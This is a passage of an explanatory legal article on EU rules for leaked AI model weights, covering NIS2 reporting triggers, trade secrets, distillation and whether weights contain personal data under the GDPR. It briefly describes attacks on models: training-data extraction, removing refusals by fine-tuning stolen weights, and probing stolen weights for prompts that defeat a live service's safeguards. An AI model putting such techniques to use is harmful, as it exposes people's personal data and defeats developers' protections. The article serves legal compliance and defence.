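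Ireland is further behind, although the rule on main establishment could give it jurisdiction over foreign technology companies with their largest European offices there. In August, the Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) described the possible cost of the delay. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2 December 2026) reported that the government has since published a bill. Under it, twelve authorities would each supervise their own sectors, led by the National Cyber Security Centre, which would also be the national CSIRT. Until parliament passes the bill, Ireland cannot enforce NIS2 duties against the US lab with its main establishment in Dublin, though Ireland's 2018 rules under the first directive may still apply to the lab as a cloud provider.

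### Would the Commission's proposal change this?

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2. The draft articles add new types of organisation, including providers of digital identity wallets and operators of undersea data cables (DLA Piper, 2026), but no category for AI developers. The Commission's introduction to the proposal mentions AI as a tool that state-backed attackers use.

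The proposal would still affect some AI companies. It introduces a class of "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. As a rule, those in Annex I sectors would be important rather than essential. For example, a model host with 400 employees and €120 million in turnover would move from essential to important, because its headcount alone puts it above the current limit. It would face lighter supervision but would still have to report leaks. The minimum size for being in scope would stay the same, according to the law firm Freshfields, so the 30-person start-up would remain outside.

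The duty to appoint a representative would also extend to every essential or important entity outside the EU that offers services there. It now applies only to certain types of provider, including cloud companies and search engines. The change would matter most to a non-EU lab that is in scope only as a research organisation.

If Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, member states will have 12 months to change their laws. The Commission must also review NIS2 by 17 October 2027 and assess whether its sectors and size limits are still appropriate. That review gives the Commission another opportunity to propose adding AI developers.

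## When must a leak be reported under NIS2?

A company covered by NIS2 must report a leak if it is a significant incident. A cloud provider that loses secret weights to an intruder almost always has to report it. An employee's accidental upload usually has to be reported too, but distillation through ordinary paid accounts probably doesn't. Organisations outside the cloud and digital categories face a vaguer test, which national authorities interpret differently.

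### Incidents and significant incidents

Article 6 of NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of the services a computer system offers. A loss of confidentiality is enough, so an intruder who copies weights from a server causes an incident even if the model keeps working normally. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a mistake can also be an incident. An attack that the company stops in time is a "near miss", which it may report voluntarily.

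Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss for the company. It is also significant if it has caused or could cause considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations. The directive sets no minimum amount for the financial loss.

A stolen copy of the weights doesn't interrupt any service, but the theft may still have to be reported. Article 23(1) describes significant incidents as those with a significant impact on the provision of the company's services, and a company might argue that this covers only interruptions. That argument is weak, because Article 23(1) refers to 23(3) for the meaning of a significant impact, and 23(3) lists financial loss separately from disruption. The more detailed rules for cloud providers also include the loss of trade secrets, which would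 make little sense if only interruptions counted.

### The triggers for cloud and other digital providers

The European Union's Implementing Regulation replaces the general test with specific triggers for cloud, data centre and managed service providers, search engines, social networks and a few other types of company. One trigger is enough. Under recital 30 the list is exhaustive, though member states may still set stricter rules. For a cloud provider with a leak, the main triggers are:

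| Trigger | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Financial loss (Article 3) | A direct loss, actual or possible, of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower |
| Trade secrets (Article 3) | Actual or possible exfiltration of the company's trade secrets |
| Death or injury (Article 3) | An actual or possible death, or considerable damage to someone's health |
| Malicious access (Article 3) | A suspected attacker's access that could severely disrupt operations |
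| Malicious compromise of service data (Article 7) | A suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data related to the cloud service |
| Wide impact on users (Article 7) | A compromise of such data, from any cause, that affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller |

For a lab that counts as a cloud provider because it sells API access, the simplest reporting trigger is a suspected malicious compromise of data related to the service. This trigger applies regardless of the size of the loss or the number of users affected. The weights used to answer customers' requests are clearly related to the service, so the lab must report a suspected theft of them even if they aren't a trade secret. The trade-secret trigger matters more for accidental leaks, and for leaks of unreleased models and training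 code, which are less closely related to the service.

### How large a loss?

The financial threshold is €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. It is therefore €300,000 for a company with a turnover of €6 million, and €500,000 for any company with a turnover above €10 million. A company with no sales in the previous year would apparently have to report any direct loss.

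The Commission's draft had a figure of €100,000, and only direct losses count, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. Direct losses have a broad meaning in Recital 36. They include the costs of investigators, lawyers, overtime and replacement equipment, as well as compensation for customers and lost revenue. They exclude fines, insurance premiums, routine maintenance and security upgrades after the incident. A company that doesn't know the exact figures must estimate them.

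Suppose a leak costs a company €120,000 for investigators, €50,000 for lawyers, €40,000 in overtime and €100,000 in refunds, and the company then spends €150,000 on better security. The upgrade doesn't count, so the loss is €310,000. The company with a turnover of €6 million has to report it under this trigger, while the company with €80 million does not. Under Article 4, smaller losses can also be added together if the incidents have the same apparent cause and occur at least twice within six months. Two leaks from the same badly configured storage folder, at €180,000 each, would together exceed the smaller company's threshold.

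The theft of a model usually harms the company by reducing its future sales. The cost of training the model is a poor measure of the loss, because the company still has its own copy. Refunds and cancelled contracts in the following weeks are easy to attribute to the leak, but a contract lost two years later to a competitor that used the stolen weights is harder to call a direct loss. The trade-secret trigger avoids this problem because it has no financial threshold.

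### Which parts of a model are trade secrets?

The Implementing Regulation takes its definition of a trade secret from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. It has three conditions:

1. The information is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
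3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The unpublished weights of a commercial model normally meet the secrecy and value conditions for a trade secret, since customers pay to use a model they cannot download. *Trade secrets in the AI era*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, lists weights and architectures among the assets best suited to trade secret protection.

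The company's own precautions are more likely to be in dispute. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *EMEA trade secrets under pressure in the AI landscape* (2026) advises businesses to be able to show what steps they took. For weights, these might include limits on who can read the files, access logs, encryption and confidentiality agreements. A lab that kept its weights in a folder open to every employee and contractor would have a weak case.

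Under this condition, a company with careless security may have no trade secret in the legal sense, and so nothing to report under this trigger. But relying on that argument would be unwise, because the company would be admitting that it had failed to protect its systems and could ruin a later lawsuit against the thief. A cloud provider that suspected an attack on its service data would have to report it anyway.

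An unpublished architecture can be a trade secret even if each component has appeared in a research paper, because the definition also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known parts. A full configuration file with unusual design choices is a good candidate, more so than a single number such as the model's width, which Carlini and colleagues recovered cheaply through an API. The definition excludes the experience and skills employees gain in their normal work, such as a general sense of what makes training stable, but an engineer who leaves with the exact settings may have taken a trade secret.

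Training code usually mixes public libraries with the company's own work. The libraries aren't secret, but the data preparation, the training schedule and the fixes for failed runs may be. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists training methods, curated datasets and fine-tuning techniques among the critical competitive advantages of AI companies.

In a fine-tuned version of an open model, only the changes made by fine-tuning can be secret. A thief with the complete fine-tuned weights can recover those changes by subtracting the public weights. Their value depends on the data and training used to produce them. Changes learned from ten years of a company's repair records could be worth a great deal to a competitor, but changes from an afternoon of training on a public dataset probably wouldn't be, because the competitor could do the same training.

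Weights that the developer has already published are not secret, so someone who copies them from the developer's server hasn't taken a trade secret. The intrusion may still be reportable for other reasons, such as access to customers' data. Weights shared with only some people are harder to classify. Mistral could give a customer the model later leaked as "miqu" and still keep it secret, provided the customer had to keep it confidential. But the model was old by the time it leaked and may have had little value left. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, so whether it was secret would depend on the terms and on how widely Meta had shared it.

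### When a host leaks a customer's model

The trade-secret trigger covers only the secrets "of the relevant entity", meaning the company that has to report. If intruders steal a customer's model from a hosting provider, it is unclear whether the provider has lost a trade secret of its own.

The Trade Secrets Directive defines the holder of a secret as whoever lawfully controls it. The customer is a more natural holder than the host, because the customer decides who may use the model and for what purpose, and the host normally has to follow the customer's instructions. The theft of a customer's model is therefore unlikely to meet the host's trade-secret trigger, although the host could also fit the definition, since it lawfully stores the file and decides which of its staff can reach the server.

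The host will usually have to report the theft anyway. If the host is a cloud provider, the customer's model is data related to its service, and Article 7 requires a report if a suspected malicious act has compromised the model's confidentiality. A breach of one customer's account is enough. Article 8 requires the same of data centre providers, and also requires a report if physical access has been compromised, for example if a stranger enters the server room. Compensation paid to the customer can also push the host over the financial threshold.

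If NIS2 covers Fireworks, the company would have to report the leak even though only a limited number of accounts had models exposed. But if a host exposes a customer's weights by accident, Article 7 requires a report only if the exposure affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them. A host that accidentally leaked one customer's most valuable model could therefore have no duty to report it, unless the leak met another trigger, such as the one for financial loss.

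A host's customer may have to file its own report. Under recital 83 of NIS2, the reporting duties apply whether an organisation runs its own systems or outsources them. If a lab within the scope of the Implementing Regulation has its weights leaked through a host, it has therefore lost its own trade secret, and its deadlines start when it becomes aware of the significant incident. It depends on the host to tell it promptly and in enough detail.

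### An intruder who may not have copied anything

Companies often know that an intruder reached a server before they know what the intruder took. The trade-secret trigger can apply at that stage because it covers incidents that are "capable of causing" exfiltration. An incident meets that description if the intruder could read the weights and send data out of the network, even if nobody can find evidence of a transfer.

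These words apply only to an event that is already an incident. Otherwise they could cover almost anything, since any phishing email might eventually lead to the theft of a model. If an attacker steals a password but a second login check keeps them out, confidentiality is intact and the attempt is a near miss. It becomes an incident once the attacker can open the files, because they are no longer confidential.

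Traffic records can narrow down what the intruder could have taken. At 1 gigabit per second, a ten-minute session can transfer at most 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of a one-terabyte weight file. If the logs are reliable and the intruder had no other way in, the company can rule out theft of the complete weights, but not of the configuration file or much of the training code, which would take seconds to copy. An intruder with permission to change or delete the weights might also be able to stop the service, which could meet the trigger for malicious access.

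The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a significant incident. Under recital 31 of the Implementing Regulation, this happens when, after a timely initial assessment, the company has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that such an incident has occurred. Since possible exfiltration is enough to make the incident significant, the company needs to be reasonably certain about the access, not the copying. A company that waits for proof that the weights were copied may therefore miss the deadline.

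### Distillation through paid accounts

A customer who pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them (distillation) hasn't seen the original weights. The developer sent the answers deliberately, and its systems worked as intended. On the ordinary meaning of Article 6, nobody has compromised the confidentiality of any data, so there is no incident and NIS2 doesn't require a report, even if the developer loses a lot of money.

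A developer could argue that the copied abilities are themselves a secret, and that its terms of service forbid customers to train competing models. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret*, which discusses US law, lists distillation among the techniques that may reveal trade secrets. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, people may study and test a publicly available product unless they have a valid duty not to acquire the secret in this way. A breach of the terms might therefore help the developer in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't show that an outsider had gained access to data the developer was keeping confidential.

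Fraudulent accounts, such as those in the campaigns that Anthropic described, make it harder to decide whether an incident has occurred. Someone who gives a false name to buy a publicly available service deceives the seller but receives only what other customers can buy. Someone who hijacks a real customer's account may also see that customer's data, which would be an incident.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues also differs from distillation because it recovers actual weights. If an outsider extracted the last layer of a secret model without permission, the attack would compromise the confidentiality of stored data even though it used only ordinary queries. Whether the attack had to be reported would depend mainly on the value of that layer by itself.

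### An accidental upload

Suppose an employee trying to publish a small open model accidentally uploads the company's secret weights to a public site. The trigger for malicious compromise doesn't apply, because nobody acted maliciously. The trigger for wide impact probably doesn't either, because the leak of a developer's own weights changes little for its users. So whether the company must report the upload depends mostly on the trade-secret trigger.

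An accidental upload of the weights to a public link should count as soon as the file is available, even if the first download comes an hour later. The trigger covers incidents that have caused exfiltration or could do so, and a public link lets any stranger copy the file. This should hold even though the Implementing Regulation doesn't define exfiltration and the word usually suggests deliberate theft in security work. The trigger also applies if the company argues that the weights stopped being a trade secret when it published them, because it concerns the loss of information that was secret until then.

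Deleting the link quickly can change whether the company must report. If the site's records show that the link was live for four minutes and nobody opened it, the event looks more like a near miss. If the records are missing, the company can't rule out that someone copied the weights, so it should report. An upload to the wrong internal folder differs because the weights haven't left the company, although contractors with access to that folder might still be able to copy them.

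### Organisations with only the general test

The Implementing Regulation doesn't apply to research organisations, hospitals or manufacturers. They are subject only to the general test in Article 23(3) and whatever their national authority has added. Two national guides from 2025 show how far interpretations of the test can differ.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) receives the reports in Belgium. Its *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025) sets a loss threshold of €250,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower, which would be €250,000 for both the €6 million company and the €80 million one. The guide also counts the exfiltration of trade secrets and any loss of intellectual property that is likely to jeopardise future revenue. But the incident must affect systems that support one of the services listed in NIS2. A Belgian organisation that keeps an experimental model on an isolated server,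 with no connection to its listed service, would not have to report the model's theft.

*Linee Guida NIS Specifiche di base*, issued in September 2025 by Italy's national cybersecurity agency (ACN), sets no minimum loss for reporting and doesn't mention trade secrets. Essential and important entities must report any loss of confidentiality to outside parties involving digital data that they own or even partly control. Essential entities must also report unauthorised access even without such a loss, including access by employees who misuse their permissions. The reporting duty generally starts nine months after the agency tells an entity that it is on the national NIS2 list, which meant January 2026 for the earliest notices, sent in April 2025.

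| | Digital providers under the Implementing Regulation | Other entities in Belgium | Entities under the Italian guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum direct loss | €500,000 or 5% of turnover | €250,000 or 5% of turnover | None |
| Secret weights copied by an outsider | Report | Report if the systems support a listed service | Report |
| Weights accessed, copying unknown | Report if copying was possible | Report if the access was suspicious and the systems support a listed service | Report if the entity is essential |

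If a hospital licensed a diagnostic model from a start-up and then leaked the weights, it would have to report the leak in Italy because it controlled the data. In Belgium, the trade-secret criterion refers to the reporting organisation's own secrets, and these weights belong to the start-up. The hospital's duty to report would therefore depend on another criterion, such as whether it owed the start-up compensation or whether the start-up faced serious financial consequences.

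### The three reports

Whichever test applies, a company with a significant incident has to send three reports to the CSIRT or the competent authority. It may have to send another in between if the authority asks.

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could feel the effects |
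| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical traces of the attack |
| Intermediate report | On request | Current status |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both run from the same moment, and the company must report earlier if it can. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

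The staged deadlines suit leaks of weights fairly well. In the early warning, the company can write just a few lines, for example that an intruder had access to a server with unreleased weights, that it suspects a crime and that it doesn't yet know whether the intruder copied anything. The incident notification can add the address of the server that received the data or a fingerprint of the attacker's software, which other companies can look for in their own networks. By the final report, the company should be able to say which files the intruder reached and how.

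These reports can be brief. Belgium's online form allows 500 characters each for the description, severity, consequences and cause of the incident. It also has fields for a timeline, the security measures that failed and whether the affected systems required two-factor authentication. The form does not require the company to reveal the design of the stolen model, and under Belgian rules only people who need the information for their work may see the report.

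After a company sends its early warning, the CSIRT should respond within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on how to limit the damage. Under Article 23(1), reporting doesn't by itself increase the company's liability, though the authority may still investigate the weaknesses that led to the leak.

### Telling customers

NIS2 gives companies two duties towards customers. One is to tell them, where appropriate, about a significant incident that is likely to harm the provision of the company's services. The theft of a lab's own weights may not meet this test if the API keeps running normally. The theft of a customer's model from a hosting provider is more likely to meet it, because keeping the model confidential is part of the service the customer paid for.

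The other duty concerns significant cyber threats, meaning those that could cause considerable damage to the company's systems or its users. The company must tell customers who might be affected what they can do to protect themselves and, where appropriate, describe the threat. After an intrusion like the one at Fireworks, that would include telling customers to replace any keys they had stored with the host. A thief with a model's weights can also search privately for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try them on the live service, so businesses that have built products on the model might need to add their own filters.

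The authority may also inform the public about an incident, or require the company to do so, if this is needed to prevent or deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. It must consult the company first.

### Does the test measure the right harm?

The trade-secret trigger depends on the company's loss, although the public may care more about what a thief could do with the model. The Belgian guide lists the theft of trade secrets under the company's own financial losses. A model that predicts which advertisements people will click on can easily meet the trigger because it is worth a lot to competitors. A lab might train another model to test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, with no plans to sell it. That model could be far more dangerous, but the lab could have difficulty showing that keeping it secret has commercial value.

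Under Article 23(3), an incident is also reportable if it is capable of causing considerable damage to others, whether or not they are customers. The Belgian guide's examples of such damage include death, injury and substantial financial consequences. A research organisation under the general test therefore seems to have a sound basis for reporting the theft of a dangerous model.

The answer works less well for cloud providers, which probably include most of the leading labs with an API. Their list of triggers is exhaustive, and the harm to others it covers is mainly death and considerable damage to health. A leaked model that could help criminals commit large-scale fraud would meet neither trigger. One that could help someone spread a disease might, but only if "capable of causing" extends to harm that depends on a thief's later decisions. The examples in recital 37 are more direct, such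 as an outage of emergency services or the loss of health data.

Under Recital 37, a company also need not collect extra information to work out whether an incident could damage someone's health. A lab that has already tested its model for dangerous abilities can rely on this less, because it already has the results. If they show that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, the lab would struggle to argue that the model's theft could not cause a death.

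The gap is smaller in practice than it seems from the objection, because the most capable secret models are usually also the most valuable, and their theft will meet the trade-secret trigger. The more serious weakness is that companies must assess the incident's severity and impact in their reports, but don't have to say what the stolen model can do. An authority could therefore receive a complete report on time without learning that the model was dangerous.

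## Does a leaked model contain personal data?

The GDPR's breach rules apply to a leak of weights only if the weights contain personal data. A language model trained on text about people usually contains some under the test the EU's data protection authorities have agreed on. Hamburg's authority has argued that language models store no personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. An architecture by itself almost never contains personal data, though the files that describe it sometimes do.

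### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national supervisory authorities. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous after training. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

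Each model therefore needs its own assessment. It counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain the data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident

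Both depend on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, a phrase from recital 26 of the GDPR. The relevant factors include the cost and time, the available technology, any extra information the person would need, and who can access the model. A public model has to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use.

This test is demanding, because a model fails if it reliably outputs even one person's address. The developer also has to supply the evidence. It can point to filters that removed personal data before training, or to differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each record's influence on the weights. It can also test the model against known attacks, although the EDPB warns that a good result is evidence only about the attacks tested. If the documentation doesn't convince the authority, it may find that the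 developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Some models cannot be considered anonymous because they are about particular people by design. Examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice and a model built to answer questions about named people from its training data.

### Hamburg's objection

Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had taken the opposite view five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that merely storing a language model doesn't count as processing personal data, because the model contains none.

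Hamburg argues that a typical language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns only how likely each token is to follow others in a given context. "Mü" often comes before "ller", but it can also come before "he" to form "Mühe", the German word for effort. It concludes that neither the tokens nor the relationships between them are information about a particular Mia Müller. By contrast, the Court of Justice's earlier cases concerned identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to single out a person or a person's property.

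The Hamburg DPA has a separate argument about models that repeat their training text. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise, and the attacker normally needs the training data to tell a real passage from an invented one. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. Researchers reported an attack that cost only $200, but the DPA replied that the $200 covered only 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

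The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file contains no names, since it stores them as letters that occur in thousands of other words. The file contains a name because the letters are in the right order. If a model reliably completes a sentence with someone's full phone number, its weights must hold the order of the digits in some form. Hamburg answers a similar objection by pointing out that encryption can be completely reversed with the right key, whereas training cannot. But a model can still contain some of its training data even if the rest is unrecoverable, just as a damaged archive still contains the tenth of its records that are legible.

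The argument from effort is stronger because it depends on how hard extraction is. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position along these lines. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether somebody is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application. Hamburg itself advises companies that run language models to add filters against extraction.

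The EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion, so a company with a leak in Hamburg would be unwise to rely on the earlier paper. The details remain unsettled in Germany. The federal data protection commissioner's (BfDI) *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* followed the opinion and was open until August 2025. Courts have also addressed the technical question, though in copyright cases rather than under the GDPR. In November 2025 a first-instance court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures.

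### How much do models memorise?

Memorisation means that the weights encode particular passages from the training data, so the model gives them an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

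In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had a language model write large amounts of text, then picked out the passages most likely to be from its training data, some of which were sensitive. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts later findings that models memorise more if they are larger, if a passage occurs more often in the training data, and if the prompt contains more of the original context. Another team extracted gigabytes of text from various models and found a way around ChatGPT's safety training.

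In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested how often the Pythia models, whose training data are public, reproduce contact details from those data. They checked by hand that 483 items in the data were real email addresses, IP addresses or phone numbers. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding an item, had it choose the most likely next token at every step, and counted the items it reproduced exactly.

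| Type of information | Model with 160 million parameters | Model with 6.9 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same with the +1 country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All 483 items | 2.7% | 13.6% |

However, a model could sometimes guess an email address it had never seen, if the text before it contained the person's name and employer. The phone numbers are harder to guess, so they are better evidence of memorisation, but the models reproduced far fewer of them.

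*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids this difficulty by giving the model no clues. Its researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with the same email header, leaving the sender, recipient and subject blank. On average over three runs, the answers contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a bankrupt company's correspondence that was in the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses found in those emails, because a model asked for an address will readily generate a fake one.

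*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memorisation from guessing by comparing passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. It tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. When continuing a passage for 10 tokens, the model got 7.54% of the old ones exactly right, compared with 1.84% of the new ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been guessing. Over 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the exact matches at that length reflect memorisation.

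Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise much more than anyone could practically extract by sampling. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of it had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage that the model produces with probability p appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p has to be at least about 3 in 100,000 for a 95% chance. Some memorised passages had probabilities closer to 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of producing one of those would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

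These results are evidence against Hamburg's claim that a language model never stores personal data, but they support its warning that plausible output proves little. They also show why the EDPB wants each model assessed, since the rates differ so much with model size, type of information and length of passage.

### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who already has the record checks whether the model predicts it unusually well, compared with similar records that weren't used in training. Membership alone can be revealing, because being in a training set drawn from an HIV clinic suggests a diagnosis. But when few of the candidates are members, false positives can outnumber correct matches. In the Wikipedia experiment, a test set to flag 0.1% of unseen 50-token passages caught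 about 2.7% of the training passages. If a thief applied a test with those rates to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag 99, so nearly four in five of the people flagged would not have been in the data. A negative result is also weak evidence, because the model may have memorised the record in a way that the test doesn't detect. The Hamburg DPA adds that the attack shows only that a record was probably used in training, not that the model stores it.

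Model inversion uses a model to reconstruct features of the people whose data it was trained on. The classic example is a face recogniser with one output for each person. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and changes it step by step until the model gives a high confidence score for a chosen person. The result can resemble that person without matching any photograph in the training data. The attack works best when each output corresponds to one individual. If the output is a broad category such as "smoker", inversion recovers a typical smoker, which isn't information about anyone in particular. Inversion can also mislead, because an attacker may infer something about a person from a general pattern that the model would have learned without that person's data.

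### Personal for one holder and not for another

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made clear that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each author's name. Only the Board could match the codes to the names.

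The Court held that the comments were personal data for the Board but not necessarily for Deloitte. They would be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other sources. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

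A developer is in a similar position to the Board because it usually still has the training data. It can match a memorised passage to its source, so it can't rely on the objection that an outsider couldn't tell whether the passage was real. The judgment also weakens Hamburg's claim that nothing in a model relates to a person. The Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to whoever expressed it, so a memorised forum post could be information about its author even if it names nobody.

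It is less clear whose ability to identify people counts when a model leaks. The Court said that this depends on the circumstances. For the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data, it looked at whether the Board could identify people when it collected the comments. The duty to report a breach also belongs to the controller, so the developer's ability to identify people should be enough. The Court added that data which seem impersonal can become personal when a controller makes them available to someone with the means to identify people, and that they are then indirectly personal for the controller too. This reasoning fits stolen weights, even though a company doesn't make them available to a thief in the ordinary sense, because the danger to the people concerned comes from what the recipient can do.

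The Court's underlying question is whether the risk of identification is insignificant in reality. A legal ban does little to reduce that risk when it comes from someone who has already ignored one by stealing the weights. A developer might argue that a means of identification doesn't count if the law forbids it, and that everything a thief does with stolen weights is illegal. On that reading, people would lose protection because somebody had committed a crime.

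EU legislators are also debating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition, in Article 4(1) of the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This might help a hosting company that stores a customer's weights without access to the training data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Parliament had not yet settled its position. In *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026), the campaign group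 noyb counted over 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules. Until the institutions agree, the current definition applies to any leak.

### What a leak changes

A developer can make personal data hard to obtain from a live service by blocking answers that contain phone numbers, training the model to refuse questions about private individuals, and suspending a customer who sends the same prompt 100,000 times. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters or the risk of suspension, and can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The EDPB notes that measures on a model's outputs can make it harder to obtain data through queries without preventing direct extraction.

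The weights also let an attacker see the probability of every possible token at every step, whereas a commercial API typically shows the probabilities of a few likely tokens at most. The attacker can therefore calculate the probability of any sentence in a single run, without waiting for the model to produce it. For example, they could complete a sentence about a named patient with each of 1,000 diagnoses and check whether one is much more probable than the rest. Cooper and colleagues also mention a decoding method that can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. An estimate based on ordinary sampling may therefore greatly understate what an attacker could recover, although finding a passage they cannot guess remains much harder than checking a guess.

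The developer also cannot repair a stolen copy. If researchers discover a new attack next year, a provider can change its API, as Google and OpenAI did after the extraction of their models' last layers in 2024. The stolen copy remains just as vulnerable, and recital 26 requires organisations to take technological developments into account.

A leak does not usually turn an anonymous model into personal data, because the EDPB's test requires the original assessment to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. A developer that relied only on filters never had a sound finding of anonymity. A developer with a well-guarded internal model could reasonably have thought that no outsider would reach the weights, but the leak disproves that assumption and the developer has to assess the model again. It can run the extraction tests itself, with the filters switched off, because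 it has both the weights and the training data.

If the weights contain personal data, an intruder copying them is a personal data breach, even if the intruder never extracts any of that data. How hard the data is to extract still affects the risk, and therefore whether the company must notify anyone.

An unfinished model can contain as much personal data as a finished one. Subramani and colleagues found that their largest model reproduced contact details with about the same accuracy halfway through training as at the end. Checkpoints like those that may have leaked from Fireworks could therefore expose the same people as the final version.

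### A chatbot, a hospital model and a sensor model

A large chatbot trained on web text will rarely qualify as anonymous. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, contains 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses. A model that memorised only one in a thousand of these would still contain more than 12,000, and the EDPB's test allows no more than an insignificant likelihood for any one person. Current chatbots are also far larger than the Pythia models, and memorisation tends to increase with size. Public information about a person is still personal data, although the harm may be smaller if the information was already public. A model may also retain text from a page that its author has since taken down. If the developer also trained the model on customers' conversations, some of the memorised text may never have been public.

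A leak of a small model fine-tuned on patient notes could be much more damaging. Small models generally memorise less, but fine-tuning often repeats the same few thousand records several times, and repetition increases memorisation. Even the Hamburg DPA accepts that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce their training data, though it doubts that this makes the models personal data in law. If the hospital started from an open model, the thief can also download the original and look for sentences to which the fine-tuned version assigns a much higher probability. The fine-tuned model probably learned those from the notes.

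The choice of fine-tuning method doesn't necessarily protect the patients. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) sets out extraction tests for three common methods, using models that fill in gaps in a text rather than writing from left to right. The first method updates all the weights, the second trains only a small file of adjustments, and the third trains on pairs of prompts and responses. The tests for the third method also check whether someone who knows the response can recover the private prompt. A hospital that trained a model to turn doctors' notes into letters would have to consider that attack, because the patient or an insurer may have the letter.

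Removing the names from the notes first would help, but might not be enough. The hospital can still link each note to a patient, so the notes remain personal data for the hospital. A thief might recognise someone from a rare disease, an age and a village. Without differential privacy or convincing test results, the hospital should assume its model contains health data.

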